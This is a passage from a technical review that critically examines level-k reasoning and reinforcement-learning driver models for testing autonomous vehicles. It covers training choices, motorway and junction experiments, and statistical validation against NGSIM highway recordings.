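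Coarse categories also prevent the driver from distinguishing urgent situations from safe ones. In the 2020 model, a "nominal" gap is 11 to 27 metres, because about half of the gaps in recordings from the US-101 highway in Los Angeles fell in that range. The car ahead counts as "approaching" if the gap closes faster than 0.1 metres per second. A driver closing at 8 metres per second on a car 12 metres ahead would hit it in 1.5 seconds, while one closing at 0.2 metres per second on a car 26 metres ahead would take more than two minutes. The model classes both cases as "nominal and approaching", so the driver responds to both with the same probabilities. Finer categories would help, but they would make the table even larger.

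Albaba and Yildiz therefore trained two versions of each driver. One receives the three-way categories for all nine cars, and the other receives the actual distances and relative speeds. Because these measurements are continuous, there are infinitely many possible observations, and a table cannot list them all.

They credit the wider view with lowering crash rates to realistic levels. This is plausible, but they also changed the road, the reward and the learning algorithm, so a comparison with earlier models can't isolate the effect of the wider view. Neither design lets a driver see the car directly behind in its own lane, even though Li and colleagues explain level 1 with a driver who changes lane instead of braking, for fear of being hit from behind. Because the trained driver can't check whether a car is there, it can learn at most that hard braking tends to go badly in general.

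### Deep Q-learning on a crowded ring

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. This works because similar inputs get similar outputs. In a table, whatever the driver learns about a shrinking gap in lane 2 has no effect on the entry for the same gap in lane 3. A network can apply what the driver learned in one lane to the other, and can produce a reasonable value for a situation that the driver never met in training.

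The training loop has four steps:

1. The driver observes the traffic, picks an action and receives a reward.
2. The program stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation in a memory that holds the latest 2,000 steps.
3. It draws a random batch of stored steps and computes a target for each: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), or just r if the driver crashed.
4. It adjusts the network's weights slightly so that its estimates move towards those targets.

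A second copy of the network supplies the values in the targets. It changes less often, so the targets don't shift every time the network is updated. Adjusting the weights for one situation also changes the values of others, so new training can undo earlier learning. Training on stored steps from the memory alongside new ones counteracts this. The discount factor γ is 0.975, so a reward 27 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

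To choose actions, Albaba and Yildiz used Boltzmann exploration, which makes an action more likely the higher its estimated value:

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(b)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b. The temperature T controls how strongly differences in value affect the choice. Suppose the driver assigns a value of 10 to keeping its speed and 8 to changing lane. Training begins with T at 50, which makes the driver only 4% more likely to keep its speed than to change lane. By the end, T has fallen to 1, and the driver is 7.4 times as likely to keep its speed. The finished policy is still probabilistic, so the driver usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes takes another, and it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

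Training in simulated traffic weakens an objection to level-k reasoning. In the merging game, a level-2 driver was certain that the other car would yield, so the severity of a crash made no difference to its choice. In simulated traffic, level-1 drivers occasionally fail to yield. A level-2 driver that trains among them will encounter some of these failures, which gives it a reason to take the severity of a crash into account.

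The training road is a five-lane ring 600 metres long. The ego vehicle shares it with 125 cars that drive one reasoning level below it, about one for every 24 metres of lane, which roughly matches the traffic density on US-101. Partway through training, Albaba and Yildiz removed 25 cars for 2,500 episodes so that the driver would also experience lighter traffic. Each of the three levels took about 20 hours to train on a computer with an ordinary gaming graphics card, whether the observations were binned or continuous.

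The seven actions have the same names as in the earlier model, but each acceleration is now a random value within a range. For "accelerate", the range is 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second squared. Albaba and Yildiz took these ranges from the US-101 recordings, so the recordings influence how hard the simulated drivers brake and accelerate. The recordings also have some influence on when they do so, because the level-0 rule and the headway reward both depend on the limits of close, nominal and far, which come from the same data. But Albaba and Yildiz did not fit the policies themselves to recorded decisions.

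The reward is again a weighted sum:

R = w₁c + w₂s + w₃d + w₄e

The term c is −1 for a crash or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The speed term s runs from −0.5 at a standstill to +0.5 at the speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The headway term d is −1, 0 or +1 when the car ahead is close, at a nominal distance or far away. The effort term e is −0.25 for gentle braking or acceleration, −0.5 for hard braking or acceleration, and −1 for a lane change. Li and colleagues had set the penalty at 1 for a lane change and 5 for hard braking, so on effort alone their 2016 driver would change lanes rather than brake hard, while the 2020 driver would do the opposite. Both preferences are believable in human drivers, but they will produce different traffic.

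### What the researchers choose by hand

Training finds a response to a given set of drivers under a given reward. The researchers must supply the level-0 policy, the reward and the number of levels, and each choice affects the drivers at every level above the point where it is introduced.

In their review, Albaba and Yildiz call level 0 the "anchoring level" and acknowledge that the behaviour of the other levels is sensitive to it. In the 2016 hierarchy, for example, level-0 drivers never leave their lane, so a level-1 driver learns that its neighbours stay where they are and that it can safely speed up past them. A level-2 driver trains among level-1 drivers and learns that neighbours do change lanes. Li gives an example in which a level-2 driver had a clear lane ahead but another car close by in the next lane. It kept its speed because the other car might have moved across, whereas a level-1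 driver would have accelerated. If the level-0 drivers had changed lanes at random, level-1 drivers would probably have learned this caution already. So we can't infer how careful a driver is from its level unless we also know the level-0 rule.

Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, mention three ways to write that rule: choosing uniformly at random among all actions, repeating a single action whatever happens, or following conditional rules based on experience. Their own model of a motorway slip road combines rules with chance. A level-0 driver on the slip road becomes more likely to look for a gap as the end of the merging lane approaches, and merges only if the gap is big enough. Köprülü and Yıldız wanted level 0 to be simple but varied enough for the next level to learn something from it.

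In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) use much more elaborate level-0 drivers, which follow an extended Intelligent Driver Model and change lanes by MOBIL. Each driver has randomly drawn parameters, including a probability of yielding anywhere from 0 to 1. MOBIL takes the driver behind into account, so these level-0 drivers already show some consideration for others, unlike the 2016 drivers. The level-1 drivers in the two studies therefore have little in common, and a finding about them in one study need not hold in the other.

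A weak level-0 rule can also make training harder. In *CHARMS*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained level 1 for a million steps among rule-based cars, and its reward swung up and down for the first 400,000. Most of their level-2 drivers settled after about 100,000. They attribute this to the level-0 cars, which do not interact with anyone. Köprülü and Yıldız found the opposite. Level 1 took about an hour and a half to train and each higher level took three hours, which they attribute to the higher policies being more sophisticated. Some of the extra time may come from computation, because the surrounding drivers follow a short list of rules in level-1 training, whereas in level-2 training the computer has to run a neural network for each of them at every step.

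Albaba and Yildiz defend the dependence on level 0 by pointing out that people make mistakes too, and that a model of people shouldn't assume perfect predictions. That is fair, but it only justifies mistakes that real drivers make, and a belief that nobody ever changes lane comes from the programmer's shortcut. Training the hierarchy twice, from two different level-0 rules, would show how much of the difference remains at level 2.

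Changes to the reward also carry up the hierarchy. If the designer gives speed more weight, level-1 drivers will take more risks, and level-2 drivers will learn to drive among risk-takers. The level-2 drivers will value speed more but also face more danger from others, so it's hard to predict whether they will be bolder or more careful. Doubling every weight changes nothing for a driver who always picks the best action, but it does affect one who uses Boltzmann exploration. With T fixed at 1 in the formula above, doubling the weights doubles every difference in value, and odds of 7.4 to 1 become 55 to 1. The size of the weights therefore determines how erratic the driver is, as well as what it prefers. The paper by Albaba and Yildiz doesn't state the weights, which makes their drivers difficult to reproduce.

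Designers often find out what a reward is missing by watching a driver exploit it. On the slip road that Köprülü and Yıldız modelled, drivers in training sometimes stopped to wait for traffic and stayed there after it had moved on. Their reward has six terms, including penalties for lingering on the slip road and for stopping unnecessarily. After training, Köprülü and Yıldız tested five saved versions of each driver, each in traffic made up of copies of itself, and kept the version with the fewest accidents. This is a reasonable way to get a competent driver, but it isn't part of the definition of level k. A best response to level k − 1 need not drive safely among copies of itself, so selecting for that makes the levels look a little more compatible than the theory implies.

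In most of these models, drivers at every level have the same goals and differ only in what they expect of others. Wang and colleagues varied both the goals and the expectations. Their level-1 driver cares about its own safety, speed and comfort, while their level-2 drivers also consider how their moves affect the cars behind. They trained eight versions of level 2, from competitive to altruistic, and then adjusted them towards recorded human driving. This gives a simulator a variety of drivers, but when a level-2 driver lets another car in, we can't tell from the model whether it does so because it thinks a step further or because the designers made it more considerate.

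The modeller must also choose the highest level to train. Li and colleagues stopped at level 2 because people in laboratory games rarely reason at level 3, and Wang and colleagues stopped there because people average about 1.5 steps of reasoning. Albaba and Yildiz went to level 3. Bouton and colleagues went to level 5, arguing that an autonomous vehicle should be able to reason further than the people around it. They also changed the training traffic, so that each driver trains among a random mixture of all the lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy but with equal shares. Odd levels learn to merge and even levels learn to hold their lane, and each new driver starts from the weights of the previous driver with the same task. Training one level takes an hour on a single processor.

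In principle, the procedure could continue forever. In the standard version, if one level's policy matched that of the level below, it would be a best response to itself, and everyone following it would be a Nash equilibrium. Bouton and colleagues caution that the iteration may never converge. In the merging game from the previous section, for example, level 1 gives way, level 2 does not, level 3 gives way again, and further training would never make consecutive levels agree.

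## Why should surrounding drivers reason about others?

A level-0 driver takes a few lines of code, while each higher level takes between an hour and a day to train. The training is worthwhile only if testing with the trained drivers reveals something about the ego vehicle that testing with level-0 drivers doesn't. Li and colleagues checked this by testing two controllers (programs that drive the ego vehicle), first among level-0 drivers and then among drivers of mixed levels.

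### Two controllers meet drivers who change lanes

One controller treats driving as a Stackelberg game, with the ego vehicle as the leader and the two cars immediately behind it as followers. It gives each possible action a score:

score = (free distance ahead, up to 63 m) + (distance to the car behind − u·T − 6 m)

u is the speed at which the car behind is catching up, and T is how far ahead the controller plans. The first bracket raises the score for open road, and the second lowers it for cutting in front of a faster car. The controller picks the action with the highest score, assuming both followers will then do whatever is worst for the controller. This assumption is more pessimistic than the one in the Stackelberg version of the merging game, where the follower did what was best for itself.

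The other controller uses a decision tree. It lists all 49 sequences of two actions, predicts where each would lead if every other car kept its lane and speed, and scores the results with the reward function used to train the level-k drivers. It then takes the first action of the best sequence. Both controllers plan this way only when the nearest car ahead is between 21 and 42 metres away. They accelerate when the gap is larger and follow the level-0 rule when it is smaller.

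Among level-0 cars, neither controller had any safe-zone violations. Li and colleagues then put 10% of the surrounding drivers at level 0, 60% at level 1 and 30% at level 2, and ran 10,000 simulations of 200 seconds at each traffic density. Both controllers had many violations. In traffic of 20 cars, the decision-tree controller had a violation in 31.8% of runs. The Stackelberg controller was less safe overall, and slower. The shares of the three levels came from a laboratory study of coordination games by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, not from observations of drivers on the road.

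The decision-tree controller's clean record among level-0 cars is poor evidence that it is safe. The controller predicts that other cars will stay in their lanes, and level-0 cars always do, so no number of runs in such traffic could have shown what happens when that prediction is wrong.

Two types of encounter caused many of the violations. In one, the ego vehicle moves left to overtake the car ahead just as that car moves left to overtake another. If the car ahead is 30 metres away and 8 metres per second slower, the gap shrinks to 14 metres during the two-second lane change, because cars in this simulator hold their speed throughout it. Braking hard to match speeds then uses another 11 metres, leaving a gap of 3 metres, which violates the 6-metre safety margin. If the ego vehicle had stayed in its lane and braked at once, it would have kept a gap of 19 metres. The Stackelberg controller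 does not help here, because the two followers it guards against are both behind the ego vehicle.

The other encounter is the blind-spot conflict from the previous section, in which the ego vehicle and a car two lanes away pull into the middle lane at once. Li and colleagues note that both situations are dangerous for human drivers too, which is a fair reason to test for them.

Violations first rise and then fall as the road fills up. On a nearly empty road, there are few cars to hit. In very dense traffic, according to Li and colleagues, cars drive slowly and mostly stay in their lanes, as in a jam. However, cars in their simulator can't slow below 62 kilometres per hour, so a real jam can't form, and violations probably fall mainly because there is little room to change lanes. A developer who tested only on a nearly full road would underestimate how often violations occur at moderate densities.

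The simulator can also help tune a controller. Li and colleagues adjusted two settings of the decision-tree controller whose effects are hard to guess. One is the weight of the first action in a sequence relative to the second, and the other is how close a car ahead must be before the level-0 rule takes over. The safest combination they found in 20-car traffic raised these from 2 and 21 metres to 2.5 and 23 metres, which cut the share of runs with a violation from 31.8% to 27.5%. Violations remained common because neither setting changes the controller's prediction that everyone else will keep going straight.

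The ranking of the two controllers is less trustworthy than the contrast between the two kinds of traffic. Li, Oyler and colleagues found the opposite ranking in an earlier version of the test, described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing*. Over 1,000 runs per density, the Stackelberg controller had fewer collisions than the decision tree. They suggested that it did better because it treats two other cars as decision-makers, while the decision tree treats none that way. The Stackelberg controller still had that advantage in the later test but did worse. Between the two versions, the researchers added hard braking and hard acceleration, shortened lane changes from three seconds to two, and replaced the decision tree's scoring, which had counted only the distance to the car ahead. Any of these changes could have reversed the ranking.

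### Junctions without traffic lights

Drivers on a motorway all travel in the same direction, but at a junction without traffic lights they arrive from different directions and must settle among themselves who goes first. Tian, Li and colleagues applied level-k reasoning to city junctions of this kind in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control*.

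Such junctions present too many situations for the reinforcement learning used on the motorway. Instead, each driver plans one second ahead, in four steps with six actions to choose from at each, and searches all 1,296 sequences for the best response to what drivers one level down would do. This search is slow, so a neural network is trained to copy its decisions, and it matched 97.8% of them on test data. The level-0 driver plans as if every other car were standing still, which makes it aggressive. Level-1 drivers therefore give way and level-2 drivers go first, as in the merging game. When Tian and colleagues put three cars at a junction, level-1 drivers sometimes blocked each other by all waiting, level-2 drivers sometimes crashed, and mixed groups generally got through.

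Tian and colleagues build larger scenes by joining four-way crossings, T-junctions and roundabouts. Each car uses the policy for its nearest junction and reacts only to nearby cars, so the simulator can handle a big map without much extra computation. One example has 15 junctions and 30 cars, half at level 1 and half at level 2. For their tests, they modelled a small part of Los Angeles with one crossing, one roundabout and two T-junctions on about 560 metres of road.

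The researchers compared two controllers for the ego vehicle. The adaptive controller estimates from each surrounding car's movements whether its driver is at level 1 or level 2, and plans a best response. The rule-based controller follows a fixed path and accelerates unless a car whose path crosses its own comes within 14 metres, when it keeps as far from that car as it can. For each kind of traffic and each density, the researchers ran 2,000 simulations and counted collisions and deadlocks, meaning runs in which the ego vehicle hit nothing but failed to get through within 300 seconds.

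The adaptive controller performed better overall. It had the fewest collisions and deadlocks among level-1 drivers and the most among level-2 drivers. Tian and colleagues credit its more sophisticated algorithm, but it also predicts other cars with the same level-1 and level-2 models that control them, so its predictions are nearly perfect once it has identified a driver's level. It wouldn't have that advantage among human drivers.

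As on the motorway, the rule-based controller's collision rate rose and then fell as traffic became denser. Here the researchers could see why, because they also counted deadlocks, which kept rising. The car hit fewer others because it spent so much time giving way, so counting only collisions would make the change look like an improvement.

The most useful result comes from tuning the rule-based controller's threshold, the distance at which it starts to yield. Tian and colleagues charged 10 points for a collision, 5 for a deadlock and 1/(v + 0.1) for a successful run at an average speed of v metres per second, so even a crawl at 1 metre per second cost less than a point. With 15 other cars on the road, they found:

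| Yielding threshold | Among level-1 drivers | Among level-2 or mixed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **6 to 7.5 m** | Good | Poor, with many collisions |
| **7.5 to 11 m** | Worst | Worst |
| **11.5 to 13 m** | Good | Good |
| **Above 13 m** | Many deadlocks | Many deadlocks |

A developer who tuned the car only among level-1 drivers might well choose 7 metres, because those drivers nearly always give way to a pushy car. The same setting would cause many crashes if some of the other drivers were pushy too. The developer would find that 12 metres is safer only by testing with both kinds of driver. This is a better argument for varying the surrounding drivers than any single failure count, because it holds even if neither level models humans accurately, as long as some people give way and others don't.

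Being more cautious didn't always help either. In one run, the rule-based car stopped inside the roundabout for a car that was still quite far away. A level-2 driver coming from the other side expected the rule-based car to keep going, didn't slow down, and hit it.

Tian and colleagues also compared their simulated drivers with recorded traffic from the INTERACTION dataset. They simulated two scenes at a T-junction, one with two cars and one with three, starting the cars from their recorded positions. With one car at level 2 and the rest at level 1, the simulation closely reproduced the real cars' behaviour. The simulated cars' average speed was lower, partly because the model caps speed at 5 metres per second, but it changed in a similar way as more cars interacted, and its 95% confidence intervals lay inside those of the recordings.

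This is weak support. Two scenes show that the model can reproduce certain human encounters if each car has the right level, but not how often real drivers behave that way. The recordings supplied only 56 scenarios, so their confidence intervals were wide and easy to fall inside. Average speed is also a poor measure of who gave way to whom, which level-k reasoning is supposed to explain.

### Rising levels as a training course

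Easy traffic can undermine training as well as testing. *Waymax* (2023) presents a driving simulator and an experiment with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). An ego vehicle trained among IDM cars collided in 6.5% of runs when tested among them, and in 25.15% when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human driving. Some of that increase occurs because replayed cars can't react to the ego vehicle. But an ego vehicle trained among replayed cars collided in only 4.91% of runs among IDM cars, slightly less often than the one trained among them. The researchers suspect that an ego vehicle trained in IDM traffic learns to exploit the way those cars behave.

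Bouton and colleagues tried to avoid this by raising the level of the surrounding drivers during training. In their scenario, a broken-down car blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and the next lane is full of slow traffic with gaps of 1 to 6 metres. The ego vehicle has 40 seconds to change lanes and must then stay in the new lane for five seconds without a crash. Every half second it chooses a target speed of 0, 3 or 5 metres per second and decides whether to change lane. It gains 1 point for passing the blockage and loses 1 for a collision. Much smaller amounts encourage it to reach the open lane and keep to its desired speed.

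A learner that starts in traffic this dense may never discover that merging is worthwhile. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that a car trained in dense traffic from the start learned to sit still in the merging lane. Training therefore began with sparser traffic of 5 to 12 cars, then moved to 10 to 14. In the 2020 version, the number of cars varies randomly between 10 and 50 throughout training, and the mix of drivers changes from stage to stage. The surrounding drivers are all level-0 at first, and trained drivers from the lower levels join them later.

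Bouton and colleagues tested each driver in traffic of 50 cars, with 500 runs for each combination of its level and the surrounding drivers' levels. The two baselines were the hand-written level-0 driver and the level-1 driver, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning produces among hand-written drivers. The level-0 driver did badly because it relies on MOBIL, a rule for sparse traffic that seldom finds an acceptable gap in these conditions. Levels 1, 3 and 5, the ones that learn to merge, all succeeded in more than 90% of runs, whatever the levels of the surrounding drivers. Levels 3 and 5 did better than level 1 among higher-level drivers, including some that level 3 had never met in training. Levels 3 and 5 performed similarly to each other. Every trained driver still collided in more than 2% of runs.

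Ordinary reinforcement learning already solved most of the problem, and the curriculum added a smaller improvement. With 500 runs, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because level 3 starts from the weights of level 1 and so has had more practice as well as a wider variety of surrounding drivers. To test whether the levels themselves matter, one could train a level-1 driver for just as long among hand-written drivers with a wider range of habits. If it matched level 3, variety and practice would be enough to explain the improvement. Because every driver in these tests came from the same hierarchy, the tests don't measure how well the ego vehicle would merge among human drivers.

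### Harder traffic or more human traffic?

Level-k traffic exposes more failures than level-0 traffic, but this does not show that it is more realistic. Even unrealistic drivers who steered at random would expose more failures than level-k drivers do.

The failure rates in the motorway test are themselves a reason for doubt. At 62 to 98 kilometres per hour, a 200-second run covers 3.4 to 5.4 kilometres. If the risk is constant, violations in 31.8% of runs mean about one every 9 to 14 kilometres. The safety margin is only a little bigger than a car, so these are collisions or very near misses, and ordinary drivers don't have one every ten minutes on a motorway. Either the controller was much worse than a human driver or the traffic was much more dangerous than on a real motorway, and we can't tell which from the count.

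Some of the danger certainly comes from the simulator. A simulated car can't abort a lane change once it has begun, whereas a human driver who sees another car heading for the same space will usually swerve back. Li and colleagues acknowledge that surrounding cars may have caused some of the collisions in the earlier version of their test. In the later version, they note that level-k drivers had far fewer violations than the two controllers. That is reassuring, but they tested each level in the traffic it had trained in, and the controllers in a mixture that was new to them.

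It is also unclear whether reasoning made the traffic harder. Both types of failure can happen when a neighbouring driver changes lane at a bad moment, whether or not that driver reasons about others. Drivers who follow MOBIL change lanes without level-k reasoning, but the test didn't include them. The test therefore shows that surrounding cars should be able to change lanes, but not that they should reason about others.

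Newer benchmarks measure realism and difficulty separately, and the two often diverge. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, ran several planners, programs that choose the ego vehicle's path, through 1,000 highly interactive scenes with different surrounding drivers. They also scored how closely most of those drivers matched recorded traffic. The table shows the results for PDM, a rule-based planner that can't change lanes. A lower planner score means harder traffic:

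| Surrounding drivers | Realism (recorded traffic scores 0.80) | PDM's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **SMART, trained to imitate recordings** | 0.74 | 30.4 |
| **Self-play, simple reward** | 0.64 | 29.2 |
| **Intelligent Driver Model** | 0.67 | 24.1 |
| **Self-play, aggressive** | 0.68 | 20.8 |
| **Self-play, normal** | 0.69 | 14.0 |
| **Self-play, cautious** | 0.68 | 8.4 |

The most realistic drivers were the easiest for the PDM planner to handle. Cautious drivers, who block the road by yielding, were the hardest, and they were about as realistic as the aggressive ones. Difficulty also depends on the planner. One trained by self-play got its lowest score against replayed traffic.

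Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, found that making traffic more realistic can reduce collisions. They replaced Intelligent Driver Model cars with drivers learned from recordings. The new drivers' times to collision (how long two cars would take to hit each other at their current speeds) were much closer to those in recorded traffic, and the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle fell from 2.33% to 1.45%. However, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, argue that passive, rule-based cars can hide a planner's faults and distort rankings, which fits what happened among the level-0 cars. A simple driver model can therefore make the failure rate too high or too low, and a change in that rate doesn't show whether the traffic has become more or less human.

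*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) attributes part of the shift in scores on such benchmarks to rules that penalise the ego vehicle for leaving the recorded human driver's path. That path becomes harder to follow as the surrounding cars become more reactive, so a planner may lose points without driving any worse.

A few more experiments would distinguish traffic that is merely difficult from traffic that resembles human driving. The easiest is to repeat the motorway test with surrounding drivers who change lanes as often as the level-k drivers do, and at similar speeds, but who follow MOBIL or time their lane changes at random. If the controllers failed just as often, level-k reasoning would add nothing to the test. Researchers could also count how often the two dangerous encounters occur in recordings of real motorways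 at the same density. If two cars converge on the middle lane far more often in the simulator, the simulator exaggerates that risk.

A more direct test would be to have people drive the ego vehicle in a driving simulator, surrounded by level-k drivers. People are already known to have few accidents in normal driving, so if they too had a violation every ten kilometres or so, the fault would lie mainly with the traffic or the simulator. If they drove without trouble, the problem would lie with the controllers, and the failures would be worth fixing. A final check would be whether a controller that does better than another among level-k drivers also does better on the road. This would require several controllers with long records in real traffic.

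## How well do level-k drivers match recorded human choices?

Simulated drivers can challenge an autonomous vehicle without driving like people, so researchers have to compare a level-k policy's choices with what real drivers did in the same situations. Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues made this comparison for a Los Angeles highway in *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data* (2019). In 2020, Albaba and Yildiz repeated it with their deep Q-learning drivers and added a second highway, near San Francisco. They concluded that level-k policies successfully model up to 77% of driver behaviour on one road and 72% on the other. But they count a situation as successfully modelled when a statistical test finds no significant difference between the driver and the model, and a test with only a few observations can miss a very large difference.

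### From video to a score

The data for both highways come from NGSIM, a set of vehicle recordings that the US Federal Highway Administration made in 2005. Synchronised cameras filmed the traffic, and software used the footage to record every vehicle's position at tenth-of-a-second intervals, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*. Albaba and Yildiz used 15 minutes of data from each road, which gave them 2,168 drivers on US-101 (7:50 to 8:05 a.m.) and 1,835 on I-80 (5:00 to 5:15 p.m.).

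The raw speeds sometimes jump by impossible amounts from one moment to the next. Where this happened, the researchers drew a straight line between the good values on either side. If the speeds read 12.0, 19.0, 4.0 and 12.3 metres per second, for example, the middle two become 12.1 and 12.2. They then recalculated every acceleration from the repaired speeds:

a = (−v₊₂ + 8v₊₁ − 8v₋₁ + v₋₂) / 12δ

Here v₊₁ is the speed one time step later, v₋₁ the speed one step earlier, and δ the length of a step.

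The level-k drivers were trained on a five-lane road, but both highways have more lanes, so the researchers treated every car beyond the fifth lane as if it were in the fifth. This crude fix puts cars that drove side by side in lanes five and six into the same lane, perhaps a metre apart. The model then treats an ordinary car in the next lane as an emergency.

For each recorded moment, Albaba and Yildiz worked out the state, meaning what the driver would have observed in the model, and which of the seven actions the driver took. If a driver spends ten recorded moments in one state, keeping speed in six, accelerating in three and braking gently in one, the driver's own policy in that state is 60% keep speed, 30% accelerate and 10% brake gently. For both drivers and models, the researchers raised any probability below 1% to 1% and rescaled the rest to keep the total at 100%.

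The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the driver's policy with the model's. It puts the actions in a fixed order, keeps a running total of the probabilities in each policy, and finds the point at which the two totals are furthest apart:

D = max |H(x) − S(x)|

H(x) is the model's total up to action x, and S(x) is the driver's. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if the driver's choices had come from the model's policy. If p is 0.05 or less, the test rejects the model for that state; otherwise, the state counts as a success. A driver's score is the percentage of successes among the states the driver visited often enough. Each of these states counts equally, no matter how many times the driver visited it. The published figures average these scores over all drivers.

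The basic form of the test is meant for continuous quantities such as height. Arnold and Emerson (2011), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Null Distributions*, note that most statistical software lacked the versions for discrete quantities. Albaba and his co-authors used a discrete version that the statistician W. J. Conover published in 1972.

### The scores on two highways

Albaba and Yildiz tested two versions of their level-k driver, one with continuous observations and one with binned observations. Their benchmark was a uniform policy, which picks each of the seven actions with equal probability in every state. They report the benchmark's average only as a difference from the level-k score. On US-101, for example, the continuous driver scored 76.7% and led by 42.7 percentage points, so the uniform policy scored 34.0%.

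| Road and minimum number of visits | Continuous observations | Binned observations | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US-101, three visits** | 76.7% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| **US-101, five visits** | 72.7% | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| **I-80, three visits** | 71.5% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| **I-80, five visits** | 64.5% | 41.9% | 6.3% |

The continuous driver scores far higher than the uniform policy in every comparison. The binned driver scores only six points higher than the uniform policy on US-101 at three visits, which Albaba and Yildiz acknowledge is not a large difference. The uniform policy's own score is a reason to be cautious about the test. A driver who chose uniformly would change lanes or try to in two out of every seven decisions, which nobody does, yet the test does not reject the uniform policy in a third of the states on US-101.

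It's also unclear how the researchers tested the continuous model. Exact distances and speeds almost never repeat, so no driver would visit the same continuous state three times. The uniform policy gets the same score whether we subtract from the continuous results or the binned ones, which suggests that the researchers grouped the recordings into the same states for both. They don't explain how they combined the continuous model's responses within each group. If they averaged over the exact situations that the real driver met, the continuous model had better information than the binned one, which is a fair advantage. But averaging also blends many definite responses into a vaguer one, and this test can favor vague predictions.

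Evidence of that kindness comes from Albaba (2021), in *Predicting human behavior using static and dynamic models*, a master's thesis that runs the same test on several rival models. The table shows the results at three visits, with the uniform policy's scores from above added for comparison:

| Model | US-101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Level-k, continuous observations** | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| **Earlier level-k model, at most five visible cars** | 60.9% | 36.0% |
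| **Level-k, binned observations** | 40.3% | 46.4% |
| **Uniform policy** | 34.0% | 14.9% |
| **Intelligent Driver Model** | 17.7% | 4.6% |
| **MOBIL, politeness 0** | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| **MOBIL, politeness 1** | 1.3% | 0.2% |

On US-101, the Intelligent Driver Model scores about half as much as a driver who acts at random, and on I-80 it scores less than a third as much. This is probably because it makes definite predictions. It gives one acceleration for each exact situation, and Albaba turned these into probabilities by sampling 100 random situations for every state. The model may well be a poor guide to individual choices, but it is unlikely to be worse than chance.

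Suppose a definite model gives a 94% probability to keeping speed, the first action on the list, and 1% to each of the other six. A driver visits the state three times and keeps speed once, accelerates once and brakes gently once. The test rejects the definite model, with a p-value of about 0.01, but retains the uniform policy, with a p-value of about 0.16. That is reasonable here, since the driver was unpredictable. Over thousands of states, though, a model that makes definite predictions can be rejected in many more ways than one that doesn't. MOBIL was also at a disadvantage because it ran without one of its inputs, the car behind in the driver's own lane. Albaba left that car out because the level-k drivers can't see it.

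The thesis results also weaken the case for giving drivers a wider field of view, as Albaba and Yildiz did. With binned observations, the nine-car model did ten points better than its five-car predecessor on I-80 but twenty points worse on US-101. The improvement was consistent only with continuous observations.

### What a pass proves

Albaba and Yildiz count a model as successful if the test does not reject it, which they say means there is not enough evidence that the model misrepresents the data. The test may not reject a model because the model is right, or because the driver visited the state too few times to show that it is wrong.

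With a single visit, the test cannot reject the uniform policy. Even the most extreme result, in which the driver takes the first or last action on the list, has a p-value of 2/7, or about 0.29. In their 2019 review, Albaba and Yildiz tried a minimum of one visit and gave this limitation as the main reason the uniform policy did so well. They also tried minimums of three and five, and the level-k models' lead grew each time.

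Three visits are not much better. There are 7³, or 343, possible sequences of three choices, and the test rejects the uniform policy for only 16 of them: those in which all three choices fall among the first two actions on the list, or all three among the last two. Take a driver with a clear habit, who keeps speed 70% of the time, accelerates 10% of the time and takes each of the other five actions 4% of the time. If keeping speed and accelerating come first on the list, the probability of rejecting the uniform policy is:

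0.80³ + 0.08³ ≈ 51%

So the test would fail to distinguish this driver from a random one about half the time. Albaba and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that, although they had dropped states with fewer than three visits, the average number of visits was still low enough that it made it hard for the test to reject what they called the "dumb policy".

The scores in the table above change as this account predicts. When the minimum rises from three visits to five, every score falls because the test can detect more of the existing differences. The uniform policy's score falls most in relative terms, by 40% on US-101 and 57% on I-80, while the continuous driver's falls by only 5% and 10%. This is good evidence that the level-k policies contain real information about how people drive. The comparison is imperfect because the higher minimum also removes the less common states, and the level-k drivers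 probably had more training in the common ones.

The test can at least show how often the model is wrong. A correct policy would pass in about 95% of states or more, since the test rejects a true model at most 5% of the time. If the level-k policies were correct in a share m of states, they would pass in at least 0.95m of them. On US-101 at three visits, this gives:

m ≤ 76.7 / 95 ≈ 81%

On I-80 at five visits, the upper limit is 68%. The policies are therefore wrong in at least a fifth to a third of the states, and the scores don't establish a minimum for how often they are right. When Albaba raised the threshold for rejection from 0.05 to 0.10, the continuous driver's score fell to 68.2% on US-101 and 63.0% on I-80, so about one state in twelve had passed narrowly, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10.

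All these calculations assume that each visit is a separate choice, which may not be true. NGSIM records a position every tenth of a second, and the 2019 review describes taking the driver's acceleration "at each measurement instant". A driver who holds a steady speed for 0.3 seconds could supply three visits to the same state without making three decisions. The papers mention no step to space out the observations.

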